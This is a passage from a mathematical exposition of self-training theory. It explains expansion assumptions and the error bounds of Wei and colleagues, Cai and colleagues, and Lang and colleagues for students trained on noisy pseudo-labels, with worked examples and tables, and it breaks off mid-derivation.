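About 90% of random links would cross between classes, so with the smallest crops the graph contained almost no information about class. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about self-training, because it used a different training method and its links reflect similarity as measured by a pretrained network, not actual overlap. The smallest crops also hold about 10 to 30 of an image's 1,024 pixels, which would leave any method with little to learn from.

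The kind of change matters as well as its strength. A shift in a random direction is as likely to move an image toward another class as toward other images of its own class, and noise strong enough to connect the images of a class could also make them unrecognizable. Cropping and color changes can move a picture of a dog a long way in pixel space and still leave it recognizable as a dog. The best changes increase c much faster than μ, and choosing them takes some knowledge of what the labels mean.

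### An additive version

The definition of (a, c)-expansion covers every small set in a class, wherever the teacher's mistakes happen to be. The proof by Wei and colleagues needs less. Let M be the teacher's mistake set, and let N*(V) be the neighbors of V that belong to the same class as the members of V they neighbor. Additive expansion with constants q and δ requires that every subset V of M with probability above q satisfies

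P(N*(V) outside M) > P(V) + δ.

Any group of mistakes larger than q must have correctly labeled neighbors of its own class whose total probability mass exceeds the group's by a margin of δ. Groups of size q or less do not have to expand, nor do sets outside M.

The multiplicative condition implies the additive one for groups of mistakes above a certain size. Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of a class and c = 5. A group of mistakes that makes up 4% of the class has a neighborhood of at least 20%. At most 10% can be mislabeled, so at least 10% lies outside the mistakes, which is more than the group's own 4%. A group of 1% is only guaranteed a neighborhood of 5%, all of which might be mislabeled too. The additive condition holds with δ = 0 for groups larger than 10%/(c − 1), which is 2.5% of the class in this example.

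The converse is false, as the ring cut into four islands shows. Its growth factor for pairs is 2.5, short of the required 3. But if the teacher mislabels any two examples on an island, the pair has the other three as correctly labeled neighbors, and each of the two has at least two such neighbors on its own. Additive expansion therefore holds, even with q = 0 and δ = 0. If the teacher mislabels three examples on an island, only two correct ones remain, and the condition fails for the group of three.

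## How consistency corrects wrong pseudo-labels

If a student gives neighbors the same label, its predictions must differ from either a wrong pseudo-label or the correct ones around it, and differing from the wrong one usually adds less to the loss. Wei and colleagues formalized this comparison in a theorem about a training objective that penalizes the student both for differing from the pseudo-labels and for giving neighbors different labels.

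### The objective and the theorem

Let D(f) be the share of examples on which the student f disagrees with the pseudo-label. The objective gives each student the score

L(f) = (c + 1)/(c − 1) · D(f) + 2c/(c − 1) · R(f) − α,

and lower is better. With c = 6, for instance, the weights are 1.4 on disagreement and 2.4 on inconsistency. The teacher error α is the same for every student, so subtracting it does not change which student scores best. It turns the score into an upper bound on the student's true error.

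The theorem has three premises:

- The teacher mislabels less than a third of every class.
- Within each class, every set no larger than the teacher's error rate in its worst class has a neighborhood at least c times as probable as the set, with c above 3.
- The allowed changes alter the true label of less than a share μ of examples.

The student with the lowest score then has a true error of at most

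2α/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1).

The limit of one third exists because a neighborhood within a class can't be larger than the class. If the teacher mislabels 40% of the dogs, the neighborhood of those dogs can be at most 2.5 times as large, since at that size it includes every dog. In the formula, c is therefore the smaller of the data's expansion factor and 1 divided by the teacher's worst-class error.

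Nobody knows c for a real dataset, but the objective is still usable because only the ratio of its two weights affects which student minimizes it. That ratio, 2c/(c + 1), lies between 1.5 (at c = 3) and 2 (for very large c). Minimizing D(f) + 2R(f) instead loosens the bound only slightly. The same proof then gives 2α/(c − 1) + 2(c + 1)μ/(c − 1), which for α = 0.10, c = 6 and μ = 0.01 is 0.068 instead of 0.064.

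### The proof for a perfectly consistent student

The argument is easiest to follow when R(f) = 0 and the student disagrees with the pseudo-labels no more often than a perfectly accurate student would. A perfectly accurate student disagrees exactly where the teacher is wrong, so D(f) ≤ α.

Let M be the set of inputs the teacher mislabels, and let α be its probability. Let V be the subset of M that the student also mislabels, and let v be its probability.

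1. V lies inside M, so it is small enough for expansion to apply. Its neighbors of the same class have probability at least cv. At most α of that can lie in M, so V has correctly labeled neighbors with a total probability of at least cv − α.
2. Each of these neighbors has a variation in common with some member of V, so a perfectly consistent student gives it the same wrong label. The two have the same true label, so the student is wrong about the neighbor too.
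3. The teacher is right about these neighbors and the student is wrong, so the two disagree there. This contributes at least cv − α to D(f).
4. The student also disagrees with the teacher wherever it corrects a mistake, which contributes α − v.
5. Adding these gives D(f) ≥ (cv − α) + (α − v) = (c − 1)v. Since D(f) is at most α, v is at most α/(c − 1).

With α = 0.10 and c = 6, the student can repeat the teacher's mistakes on at most 2% of examples. If it repeated them on 3%, those examples would have a neighborhood of at least 18%, of which at least 8% would have correct pseudo-labels. The student would contradict the pseudo-labels on those 8% and on the 7% where it corrects the teacher, for a total of 15%. A student that predicts every true label contradicts only 10%.

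The student can also make new mistakes, on examples that the teacher labeled correctly. If these have probability w, then D(f) is at least w + (α − v), and since D(f) is at most α, w can be no larger than v. The student's true error is v + w, so it is at most 2v, which is at most

2α/(c − 1).

This is below α only if c − 1 is greater than 2, which is why c must exceed 3. With c between 2 and 3, the argument still shows that the student corrects some of the teacher's mistakes, but it doesn't rule out enough new mistakes to cancel the gain.

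### Students that are sometimes inconsistent

No trained network is perfectly consistent. An inconsistent example breaks step 2, because it can be next to a member of V and still have the right label. The full proof therefore counts every inconsistent example as a loss.

Let V now contain only those shared mistakes on which the student is consistent. Each correctly pseudo-labeled neighbor of V is then either inconsistent or an example on which the student contradicts the teacher. The same is true of every example in M that lies outside V. The sum in step 5 therefore becomes (c − 1)v ≤ D(f) + R(f), or

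v ≤ (D(f) + R(f))/(c − 1).

The limit on new mistakes loosens as well. Up to R(f) of the teacher's mistakes may be inconsistent examples, where the student need not disagree with the teacher, so w can be as large as v + R(f) + D(f) − α. Counting all inconsistent examples as errors adds another R(f). The total is

true error ≤ 2v + 2R(f) + D(f) − α,

and substituting the limit on v gives exactly L(f). A student's true error is thus never larger than its score, whichever student it is.

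A student that always predicts the true label has D(f) = α and R(f) below μ, so its score is below 2α/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1). The lowest score among all students is therefore also below this bound. The error of the student with that score is at most its score, so its error is below the bound too, which proves the theorem.

Wei and colleagues derive the same inequality from additive expansion, which requires only that groups of mistakes above a size q have enough correctly labeled neighbors. If the examples on which the student is inconsistent or contradicts the teacher make up at most α + δ, its true error is at most 2(q + R(f)) + D(f) − α. This version covers some cases that the multiplicative theorem does not. On the ring cut into four islands, with two mislabeled examples on each, it implies that a perfectly consistent student with D(f) ≤ α makes no mistakes.

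### What the bound guarantees

For a teacher error of 10%, c = 6 and μ = 0.01, the bound is

2(0.10)/5 + 2(6)(0.01)/5 = 0.04 + 0.024 = 0.064.

The student makes at most 64 mistakes for every 100 the teacher makes. More than a third of this bound comes from μ, even though allowed changes alter the true label of only 1% of examples.

The bound is below the teacher's error only if

μ < α(c − 3)/(2c),

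which is 0.025 here. Better expansion relaxes this condition, but only up to a point, since the right-hand side never reaches α/2. A very accurate teacher therefore needs very clean separation. A teacher with 2% error gets no guarantee once μ reaches 1%, however well the data expand.

The cap on c is 1/α, so it is lower for less accurate teachers. With this cap, the largest μ for which the theorem can guarantee an improvement is α(1 − 3α)/2. This peaks at 1/24, or about 4.2%, for a teacher with an error of one sixth. If the allowed changes alter the true label of more than 1/24 of examples, the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement for any teacher.

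The bound can also help in choosing how strong the allowed changes should be. Suppose the two Gaussian classes have means six standard deviations apart and the teacher mislabels 16% of each. If an allowed change can shift an example by half a standard deviation, c is 3.14 and μ is 0.6%, so the bound is 16.8%, slightly above the teacher's error rate. The bound falls to 13.1% for shifts of one standard deviation, then rises to 22% for shifts of one and a half.

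Wei and colleagues also state the theorem in a weaker form, which requires c above 5 and a teacher that mislabels less than a fifth of every class. This version bounds the student's error by 4α/(c − 1) + 4μ. In the example with α = 0.10, the bound is 0.12, which would not show any improvement.

### How loose the bound is on the ring

On the uncut ring of twenty examples, where each example neighbors the three on either side, a teacher that mislabels two adjacent examples has α = 0.10 and c = 4. If every class looks like this and no allowed change crosses between classes, then μ = 0 and the student's error is at most 2(0.10)/3, or about 6.7%. This is an average of about 1.3 mistakes per ring, compared with the teacher's two.

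The best-scoring student makes no errors. Any student that uses more than one label on a ring is inconsistent on at least three of the ring's twenty examples. Even a single odd label makes three examples inconsistent, because an allowed change can turn the odd example into either of its two neighbors, and either neighbor into the odd example. With c = 4, the weight on inconsistency is 8/3, so three inconsistent examples out of twenty add a penalty of 0.40. Contradicting both wrong pseudo-labels adds only 5/3 · 0.10, or about 0.17. The best student therefore gives the whole ring one label, and the penalty is lowest when that is the label the teacher gave to 18 of the 20 examples.

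Much of the slack comes from step 1 of the proof, which writes off every neighbor that lies in M. That is too pessimistic for a perfectly consistent student. Such a student is wrong about all the same-class neighbors of V, including those in M, so the neighbors in M are shared mistakes and already belong to V. They take up at most v, not α. The correctly labeled neighbors then have probability at least (c − 1)v, and the total disagreement is at least

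(c − 1)v + (α − v) = α + (c − 2)v.

If c is above 2 and the disagreement is at most α, v must be zero, and there can be no new mistakes. A perfectly consistent student that matches the pseudo-labels at least as often as the true labels do therefore makes no mistakes at all. The student that minimizes L(f) need not be perfectly consistent, so the teacher's error remains in the theorem. Cai and colleagues removed it by making low inconsistency a strict requirement instead of one of two terms in the objective. Under their conditions, the student's error goes to zero as μ does, even if the teacher's error does not change.

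### Training without the consistency term

If the objective contained only D(f), the best student would again be a copy of the teacher. Expansion would not help, because the objective would not penalize the student for labeling an example the teacher got wrong differently from its neighbors.

The inequality between true error and score also shows how inconsistent such a copy must be. A copy has D(f) = 0 and a true error of α, so its score must be at least α. This is possible only if

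R(f) ≥ α(c − 1)/c.

In the running example, a copy of the teacher is inconsistent on at least 8.3% of examples and a student that predicts the true labels on less than 1%, so the consistency term distinguishes them without using true labels. The table compares three students for α = 0.10, c = 6 and μ = 0.01, assuming ten equally common classes.

| Student | D(f) | R(f) | Score L(f) | True error |
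|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher | 0 | at least 0.083 | at least 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gives every true label | 0.10 | below 0.01 | below 0.064 | 0 |
| Gives everything one label | about 0.90 | 0 | about 1.16 | 0.90 |

A small weight on consistency may not be enough. Suppose the loss weights each inconsistent example λ times as heavily as a disagreement with the teacher. In this example, a student that predicts the true labels is guaranteed a lower loss than one that copies the teacher only when λ is at least about 1.4. With a smaller λ, the copy may still have the lower loss, depending on where the teacher's mistakes lie among neighboring examples.

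### Recovering the classes without any labels

The last row of the table shows why consistency needs something to work against. Pseudo-labels can play this part, but so can a rule that the student must use every label often enough. Wei and colleagues prove a theorem for this case, in which there is no teacher at all. The student minimizes R(f), subject to the condition that each label covers a share of examples greater than

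max{2/(c − 1), 2} · R(f).

Without labels, a student can find the groups but cannot know which group is called "dog". The error therefore counts mistakes under whichever renaming of the groups fits best. If sets of up to half of each class expand by a factor c above 1, and if the smallest class makes up more than max{2/(c − 1), 2} · μ of the data, then this error is at most

max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ.

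For c = 1.5 and μ = 0.01, every class must make up more than 4% of the data, and the student misplaces at most 3% of examples.

The proof considers classes that the student splits between labels. Suppose it consistently gives a minority of the dogs a different label from the rest. Any dog that neighbors this minority but isn't part of it must be inconsistent, because a consistent neighbor would have the same label and so belong to the minority. By expansion, there are at least c − 1 times as many of these inconsistent neighbors as there are examples in the minority. A student with little inconsistency can therefore have only small minorities. The condition on label use ensures that no label consists of minorities alone, so each label must dominate some class. Since there are as many labels as classes, they match one to one.

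An expansion factor barely above 1 is enough here because there are no wrong pseudo-labels to correct. But the bound is weak for a class with a bottleneck. On the ring of 2,000 examples, where c is 1.006, the bound is about 168μ. Even if only one example in a thousand had an unstable true label, the bound would allow an error of 17%.

Neither theorem replaces the other. On the ring of twenty with perfect separation, the label-free theorem guarantees zero error, while the theorem with a teacher allows up to 6.7%. But the label-free theorem does not apply if the class of dogs consists of several breeds that no allowed change connects, because a whole breed then has no neighbors outside itself. The theorem with a teacher can still apply, because it only requires sets up to the size of the teacher's mistakes to expand, and they can do so within a breed. The pseudo-labels then provide the information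 that the breeds belong to the same class, which the neighborhoods cannot provide.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the label-free result helps explain why contrastive learning benefits from strong changes to images. The connection is loose because contrastive methods learn representations rather than assign labels.

### From the population to a training set

So far D(f) and R(f) have been averages over all possible examples. To bound them from a finite sample, Wei and colleagues use the all-layer margin, a measure from earlier work by Wei and Ma. For a given label, this margin is the size of the smallest combined disturbance to the layers' outputs that makes the network predict a different label. All layers can be disturbed at once, and each disturbance is measured relative to the size of that layer's input. If the network already predicts a different label, the margin is zero.

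An example's robust margin is the smallest margin over all its allowed variations, measured for the label the network gives the example itself. It is zero if any variation gets a different label. A large robust margin means that the network gives the example and its variations the same label, and would still do so if its layers changed slightly.

Choose two thresholds, t₁ and t₂. Let D̂ be the share of training examples whose margin for the pseudo-label is at most t₂, and R̂ the share whose robust margin is at most t₁. With high probability over the draw of n unlabeled examples, the student's true error is at most

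(c + 1)/(c − 1) · D̂ + 2c/(c − 1) · R̂ − α + E.

This is the score L(f) with stricter counts taken from the training set, plus an error term E. The main part of E is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

√h · (sum of the layers' weight norms) · (1/t₁ + 1/t₂)/√n,

where h is the width of the widest hidden layer. Four times as many unlabeled examples halve it, and halving both thresholds doubles it. Nothing in the expression grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A network with huge weights or very narrow margins can still make the bound useless. The theorem also leaves out constant factors, so it describes how the error term shrinks without giving a number for any particular network.

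Ideally, the network would have narrow or zero margins only on the wrong pseudo-labels, so that D̂ is close to α, and wide robust margins nearly everywhere. For networks with smooth activation functions, the margin gets larger when the layers respond less sharply to changes in earlier layers. This gives researchers something they can measure on training data, but it does not show that training on pseudo-labels produces a network with these margins.

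### Whether training finds the best student

The theorems describe what Wei and colleagues call "the minimizers of population objectives". They do not show that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights step by step, reaches such a minimizer. D(f) and R(f) count yes-or-no events, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves both unchanged and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Practical methods replace them with smoother losses and search for a single damaging variation instead of checking all the allowed ones.

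These substitutes can conflict with what the theorem requires. Cross-entropy loss heavily penalizes confident disagreement with a pseudo-label, so it pushes a student that rejects a wrong pseudo-label to do so with low confidence, and a small change to the input may then flip its answer. As Wei and colleagues note, consistency training combined with cross-entropy enforces real stability only where the student agrees with the teacher. The theorem also requires the student to be stable where it corrects the teacher.

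The inequality between true error and score holds for every student, including those that only approximately minimize the score. A student that scores 0.01 above the minimum has a bound that is only 0.01 higher. But the allowance for inconsistency is small. With α = 0.10 and c = 6, a student that disagrees with 10% of the pseudo-labels and is inconsistent on 5% of examples has a score of 0.16, so the theorem does not rule out that it is worse than its teacher. Researchers also cannot compute their student's score unless they know c and α.

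Proofs that follow the training process exist for simpler models. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) analyzes gradient descent on pseudo-labels for certain mixture models. It shows that if the input has d variables, on the order of d labeled examples are enough to train the initial teacher. It leaves neural networks to future work because their training problem is not convex, so gradient descent could converge to a poor solution. *How unlabeled data improve generalization in self-training?* proves convergence for networks with one hidden layer. Neither proof covers the deep networks to which the expansion theorem applies.

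### Further rounds

The theorem covers one round. It is tempting to make the student the next teacher and apply the bound again. With c = 6 and μ = 0.01, each round would turn a bound of α into 0.4α + 0.024, so the sequence would run 10%, 6.4%, 5.0%, 4.4% and so on, approaching 4%. In general it approaches

2cμ/(c − 3).

If the teacher's error is below this level, the bound allows the student to be worse than the teacher. For example, a teacher with a true error of 2% could produce a student with an error of 3.2% without violating the theorem. The bounds would shrink to zero only with perfect separation.

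Even this calculation assumes that the premises still hold in every round. The premises concern the teacher's worst class, while the theorem limits only the student's average error. With a bound of 6.4%, the student could mislabel every example in a class that makes up 2% of the data, and it would then not qualify as a teacher for the next round. But c can rise between rounds if mistakes become rarer in every class, because smaller sets often expand more.

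*Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) analyzes repeated rounds of self-training for linear models on Gaussian mixtures. It finds that these rounds improve the classifier but can get stuck before reaching the best solution, and that leaving out low-confidence examples provably helps. Cai and colleagues mention a refined result by Wei and colleagues that uses repeated training to reduce the dependence on the teacher's error, but still requires a mostly correct initial teacher.

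### Rare classes and missing labels

The gap between average and worst-class error also matters for researchers who use the theorem to justify training on rare classes. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) cites it, with c above 3, to support keeping the noisy pseudo-labels of rare classes, which more cautious methods discard. The counting argument applies within each class, so a rare class with good expansion can benefit. But the student that minimizes the average score may do poorly on a rare class because a small gain on a common one outweighs the loss. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* addresses this by proving a version of the theorem that weights errors on some classes more than others, which also requires a weighted expansion factor above 3.

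The theorem is hard to apply to teachers that leave some examples unlabeled, such as the two-word rule for film reviews. Applying it directly means counting each missing label as a mistake, and the theorem holds only if the teacher gets less than a third of each class wrong. Lang and colleagues calculate that the teacher must therefore label at least two thirds of the examples, which few handwritten rules do. They also object to the theorem's strict, worst-case standard of consistency, since students often improve on their teachers without being trained against worst cases.

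## Weaker conditions on data, teacher and student

Wei and colleagues assume an expansion factor above 3, a teacher that labels more than two thirds of every class correctly, and a student that gives nearly every example the same label as all its variations. Few real problems clearly meet all three conditions. Later theorems loosen each condition but add others.

### Expansion within subpopulations

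Cai and colleagues divide the data into subpopulations, such as breeds of dog, each with a single true label. The subpopulations appear only in the analysis, so nobody has to identify them. Sets of up to half a subpopulation's size must expand within it by a factor c, which can be any number above 1.

In every subpopulation, the teacher must give the right label more often than any other label, by a margin γ. If it labels 80% of whippets as dogs and 20% as cats, its margin on whippets is 0.6. With many classes, the right label doesn't need a majority. A teacher that labels 40% of whippets as dogs and gives no other label to more than 30% has a margin of at least 0.1, although its 60% error is far above the earlier theorem's limit of one third.

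The training objective also changes, making consistency a hard constraint. Among all students with R(f) ≤ μ, training selects the one that disagrees with the teacher least. The true labeling must satisfy the same constraint.

Cai and colleagues designed the theorem for cases where the teacher learned from one population, the source, and the student will work on another, the target. The teacher may be wrong about everything in the target, as long as source and target examples of the same subpopulation together satisfy the expansion condition. Let r be an upper limit on how many times more common a subpopulation is in the target than in the source. The student's error on the target is at most

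max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8rμ/γ.

For ordinary self-training, source and target coincide, so r is 1 and the 8 becomes a 4.

The teacher's error rate does not appear in this bound. The argument is simplest for a single population:

1. In each subpopulation, find the label that the student gives to the most consistent examples, and call everything with a different label the minority. Consistent members of the minority can have neighbors outside it only where the student is inconsistent. Expansion therefore limits all the minorities together to a share C = max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · μ of the data.
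2. The student is now nearly constant on most of the data, and what remains open is which label it uses where. In a subpopulation where its main label is wrong, it disagrees with the teacher more often than the true label would, by at least γ minus the minority's share.
3. The selected student disagrees with the teacher no more often overall than the true labeling does. Subpopulations with a wrong main label can therefore make up at most C/γ of the data.
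4. The total error is at most C + C/γ, which is within the theorem's 4C/γ.

The teacher's labels are used only as a majority vote in each subpopulation. A 60–40 vote gives the same label as a 95–5 vote, but less inconsistency can overturn it, so γ is in the denominator.

When the ring is cut into four islands of five examples, each island satisfies (0.5, 2.5)-expansion. If there are two classes and the teacher mislabels two examples on every island, its error is 40%, but with perfect separation the student makes no mistakes. If the teacher mislabels three examples on an island, most of its labels there are wrong, and the student mislabels the whole island.

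Once c reaches 2, the bound is 24rμ/γ and further expansion doesn't improve it. With r = 1, a two-class teacher that errs on 20% of each subpopulation gives γ = 0.6, so the student's error is at most 4% when μ = 0.001. If the teacher errs on 40% instead, γ is 0.2, and with μ = 0.01 the bound is 120%, which is uninformative.

The theorem therefore improves on Wei and colleagues' bound mainly when the classes are very well separated. For a two-class teacher with 10% error in every subpopulation and c = 6, the self-training version gives a bound of 15μ, while theirs is 0.04 + 2.4μ. At μ = 1% these bounds are 15% and 6.4%, and at μ = 0.1% they are 1.5% and 4.2%. They are equal at about μ = 0.3%.

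The hard constraint also has a practical drawback, because whoever trains the student must choose its limit, μ. The limit must be high enough to allow the true labeling, but setting it too high weakens the guarantee. Cai and colleagues analyze the best student under the constraint but not how to find it.

Their experiment used a penalty for inconsistency instead of a constraint. They used photographs in 30 broad categories, such as insects, and put different kinds of each category in the source and the target. A network trained only on the labeled source classified 56.7% of target images correctly. Further training with FixMatch, which trains the network to give the same answer for mildly and strongly altered copies of an image, raised this to 72.6%. About four points of that result came from an added step that adjusts how often the network predicts each category. The better of two methods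 that instead make source and target features similar reached 64.0%. The experiment shows that consistency helps when subpopulations change, but it did not measure c, γ or μ.

### Which mistakes a student can make

The two-word rule for film reviews labels only about 6% of them. To handle such teachers, Lang and colleagues take one class at a time and divide its examples into three groups:

- G, the examples with a correct pseudo-label,
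- M, the examples with a wrong one,
- T, the examples to which the teacher gives no label.

Here α is the share of wrong pseudo-labels among the labeled examples of the class (G and M together), and it must be below one half.

Expansion becomes a relation between two groups. Write P(V | A) for the share of group A that lies in a set V. A collection of subsets of B expands to A, with factor c and cutoff q, if every set V in the collection with P(V | B) > q satisfies

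P(N(V) | A) > c · P(V | B).

Under relative expansion with c = 0.5, for instance, a set that contains 80% of B must have neighbors that make up more than 40% of A. If the collection includes all of B, c cannot usefully exceed 1, because a neighborhood's share of A cannot exceed 100%.

The collection contains only sets that some available student could produce, such as the part of G that it labels correctly and consistently. It can therefore be much smaller than the collection of all subsets. Twenty examples on a line have 1,048,576 subsets, but only 40 of these can be the exact set of examples that a two-class student gets wrong if it splits the line at one point. A subset with no neighbors doesn't matter if no student errs on exactly that subset.

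The drawback is that expansion no longer depends only on the data. In the film example, the bag-of-words student and the embedding student have the same data and teacher but can make different mistakes, so one may satisfy the condition when the other doesn't.

### Correcting labels with relative expansion

Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues covers pseudo-label correction. It has two premises:

- The subsets of G that students can label correctly and consistently expand to M, with some factor c above 0 and a cutoff q below ¾(1 − 2α).
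- The trained student contradicts the pseudo-label or is inconsistent on at most a share (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the labeled examples.

The student's true error on the labeled examples of the class is then at most

D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) · R,

where D is its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and R is the share of examples with at least one neighbor that it labels differently. Both are shares of the labeled examples in that class.

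If R = 0, the student is wrong only where it disagrees with the teacher or the teacher is also wrong, so its error is at most D + α. This sum counts twice every teacher mistake that the student corrects, once as a disagreement and once as a teacher error, even though the student is right there. If the student corrects a share m of M, subtracting both counts lowers the bound to D + α(1 − 2m).

It remains to show that m is large. The second premise ensures that the student is right on at least three quarters of G. By expansion, the neighbors of these examples make up at least a fraction 3c/4 of M. A consistent student gives those neighbors the same label as the examples, which is also the neighbors' true label, so m is at least 3c/4.

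Rounding the student's success on G down to three quarters wastes a good deal. Lang and colleagues also prove a sharper bound,

[D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αR] / (1 − 2c′α), with c′ = c/(1 − α + cα),

for students that contradict the pseudo-label or are inconsistent on at most a share 1 − q − α. For α = 0.10, c = 0.8, D = 0.10 and R = 0, the simple bound is 8% and the sharper one 4.4%.

Expansion also limits how well a consistent student can fit the wrong labels. Even if it labels all of G correctly, it must correct a share c of M, so it disagrees with the teacher on at least cα of the data. The table gives the sharper bound for α = 0.10 and R = 0, first for a student whose disagreement is exactly cα and then for one that disagrees with 10% of the pseudo-labels, as a perfectly accurate student would.

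| c | Lowest possible disagreement | Error bound at that disagreement | Error bound at 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 10.6% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any positive c meets the theorem's premise, but a small c guarantees an improvement only if the student fits the pseudo-labels closely. If the student's predictions differ from the pseudo-labels on 10% of examples, c has to be above about 0.53 to guarantee an improvement.

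A student that copies the teacher exactly has D = 0, but it is again too inconsistent to satisfy the theorem's second premise. All but at most a share q of G has neighbors in M, and the copy labels those neighbors differently.

Wei and colleagues bound the error of the best-scoring student in advance, from α, c and μ. The new bound depends on D and R, so researchers can evaluate it only once they have a student. It does not contain μ, but separation still matters because an accurate student cannot be consistent where neighbors belong to different classes, and this inconsistency raises R.

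### The direction of expansion

Wei and colleagues' theorem uses the neighbors of the wrongly labeled examples, whereas Theorem 4.1 uses the neighbors of the correctly labeled ones.

Starting from M suits a proof about costs, in which a consistent student that repeats mistakes must contradict the teacher on their correctly labeled neighbors. This deters the student only if those neighbors outweigh the repeated mistakes. In relative terms, a group that makes up a share v of M has probability αv among the labeled examples, and its neighbors in G have probability at least c(1 − α)v. The cost is larger only if

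c > α/(1 − α).

For α = 0.10 the threshold is 0.11, and for α = 1/3 it is 0.5. So even this direction can work with c below 1 when c is measured relative to the sizes of the groups. The factor above 3 in the original theorem is on a different scale because it compares probabilities within the whole class.

Theorem 4.1 relies on what the student already gets right and does not need to compare the sizes of two groups. If the part of G that the student gets right touches 30% of the mistakes, a consistent student corrects at least those 30%, whatever happens to the rest. This is why c can be any positive number.

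Suppose half of the wrongly labeled reviews have many correctly labeled paraphrases, and the other half are so unusual that nothing resembles them. The multiplicative condition of Wei and colleagues fails because the unusual half has no neighbors outside itself. Theorem 4.1's expansion condition still holds with c = 0.5 if every large subset of G has the whole ordinary half among its neighbors. A student that corrects the ordinary half and fits all the other pseudo-labels has half the teacher's error.

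The expansion assumption of Wei and colleagues can also hold where Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply. Suppose α is 0.10 and the mistakes border on only 30% of G, but every group of mistakes has correct neighbors 2.7 times as probable as itself. Counting its own members, each group then has a neighborhood 3.7 times its size, which satisfies their assumption. But a student could be right on the other 70% of G, which borders on no mistakes, so the cutoff q would have to be at least 0.7. Theorem 4.1 allows only values below 0.6. The sharper version allows the higher cutoff, but only for students that contradict the pseudo-labels or are inconsistent on at most 20% of the labeled examples.

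### Examples the teacher never labels

Most film reviews contain neither "incredible" nor "horrible", so a student never sees a pseudo-label for them. Theorem 4.2 of Lang and colleagues bounds its error on this group, T. It assumes that

- the subsets of T that students can get consistently wrong expand to G,
- the subsets of T that they can get consistently right expand to M,
- the trained student has D + R_T < c(1 − q − α), where R_T is the share of T on which it is inconsistent.

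Both expansions have factor c and cutoff q. The student's error on T is then at most

(1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · R_T + max{q, (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))}.

It may seem odd that a theorem about accuracy requires unlabeled examples to have neighbors with wrong pseudo-labels. The reason is that these neighbors account for disagreement that would otherwise look like a bad sign. Suppose a consistent student is wrong on a share u of T. Those examples have neighbors in at least a share cu of G, where the student contradicts correct pseudo-labels. The rest of T has neighbors in at least a share c(1 − u) of M, where the student contradicts wrong ones. Adding the two gives

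D ≥ (1 − α)cu + αc(1 − u),

and solving for u gives the second term in the bound.

With α = 0.10, c = 0.8, D = 0.10, q = 0 and R_T = 0, the student is wrong on at most 3.1% of the reviews that the rule skipped. If we assume only the links from T to G, all the disagreement might come from mistakes on T, and the bound is D/(c(1 − α)), or 13.9%. The limit on D + R_T excludes students that are wrong about almost all of T, and such students would have to contradict a large part of G.

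The theorem doesn't depend on how much the teacher labels, so it can apply to a rule with 6% coverage. It does require labeled and unlabeled examples to be similar enough. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) likewise notes that the improvement relies on the labeled and unlabeled regions having similar distributions. A rule that labels only short reviews might leave long ones without any labeled neighbors, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

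### Consistency on average

So far, R has been the share of examples with at least one neighbor that the student labels differently from the example itself. Lang and colleagues relax this by introducing a tolerance η. They define R_η as the share of examples for which the student labels more than a fraction η of the neighbors differently. Setting η = 0 gives R again.

The link to average-case consistency is Markov's inequality. Let θ be the probability that the student gives a random example and a random neighbor of it different labels. Then

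R_η ≤ θ/η.

If the average share of an example's neighbors that are labeled differently is at most θ, then at most θ/η of the examples can fail by having more than a share η of such neighbors. Any more failures would by themselves push the average above θ. With θ = 0.5% and η = 5%, at most 10% of examples fail. For α = 0.10, the simple bound in Theorem 4.1 multiplies this failing share, R, by 0.25, so the failures add up to 2.5 percentage points. Lang and colleagues also extend Wei and colleagues' additive bound to average-case consistency. That version multiplies R by 2, so the same failures add up to 20 points.

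The tolerance lets a correctly labeled example pass while disagreeing with a few of its neighbors, and those few may be exactly the wrongly labeled ones it was supposed to correct. Ordinary expansion doesn't prevent this, because a neighborhood can count as large even if most of it is connected only weakly.

Robust expansion removes such neighborhoods. It gives each pair of neighbors x and x′ a link with weight P(x)P(x′). For a set V, it ignores links with up to a share η of V's total link weight, chosen to leave as little of group A connected to V as possible. The share of A still connected is the robust neighborhood size, and it must exceed c · P(V | B).

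Suppose 20% of the link weight from a set of correct examples leads to M, and the links reach half of M. If the weight is spread evenly, ignoring 5% of the total disconnects a quarter of those mistakes and leaves 37.5% of M connected. Suppose instead that a few hubs, making up 2% of M, receive 17 of the 20 percentage points, and the other 48% of M shares the remaining three. Ignoring those three points disconnects everything except the hubs, and ignoring two more disconnects some of the hubs as well. The ordinary neighborhood still includes half of M, but the robust one now includes less than 2%.

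With this definition, the earlier proofs work almost unchanged. Each passing example agrees with at least a fraction 1 − η of its neighbors. The neighbors reached through agreeing links therefore carry at least a fraction 1 − η of the link weight, so the size of this set is at least the robust neighborhood size. Theorem 4.3 states that Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 hold with robust expansion in place of expansion and R_η in place of R.

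Every example may now have a neighbor that the student labels badly. However, the data must meet a stricter condition, which can be severe when mistakes are rare. If at most a share η of the links from a correct set lead to M, ignoring those links disconnects all of M from that set. With α = 0.10 and links spread in proportion to the size of each group, η must therefore be below 10%. To keep R_η under 10%, θ must then be below 1%. If most neighbors have no pseudo-label, an even smaller share of links leads to M, and η must be smaller still unless the definition of neighbors excludes unlabeled examples.

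### Independent views as a special case

Blum and Mitchell's theorem on co-training with independent views follows from these results. The teacher uses only the page text, and the student uses only the link text. Two pages count as neighbors if they have the same class and the same link text, which gives R = 0.

Let W be the set of link texts for which the student correctly labels course pages. Whether a course page belongs to G, M or T depends only on its page text, which is independent of the link text, so the share of pages with link text in W is the same in all three groups. If the student is right on 40% of G, the neighbors of those pages make up exactly 40% of M. The two shares are equal for sets of every size, so c = 1 and q = 0.

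Putting c = 1 and R = 0 into the sharper bound gives

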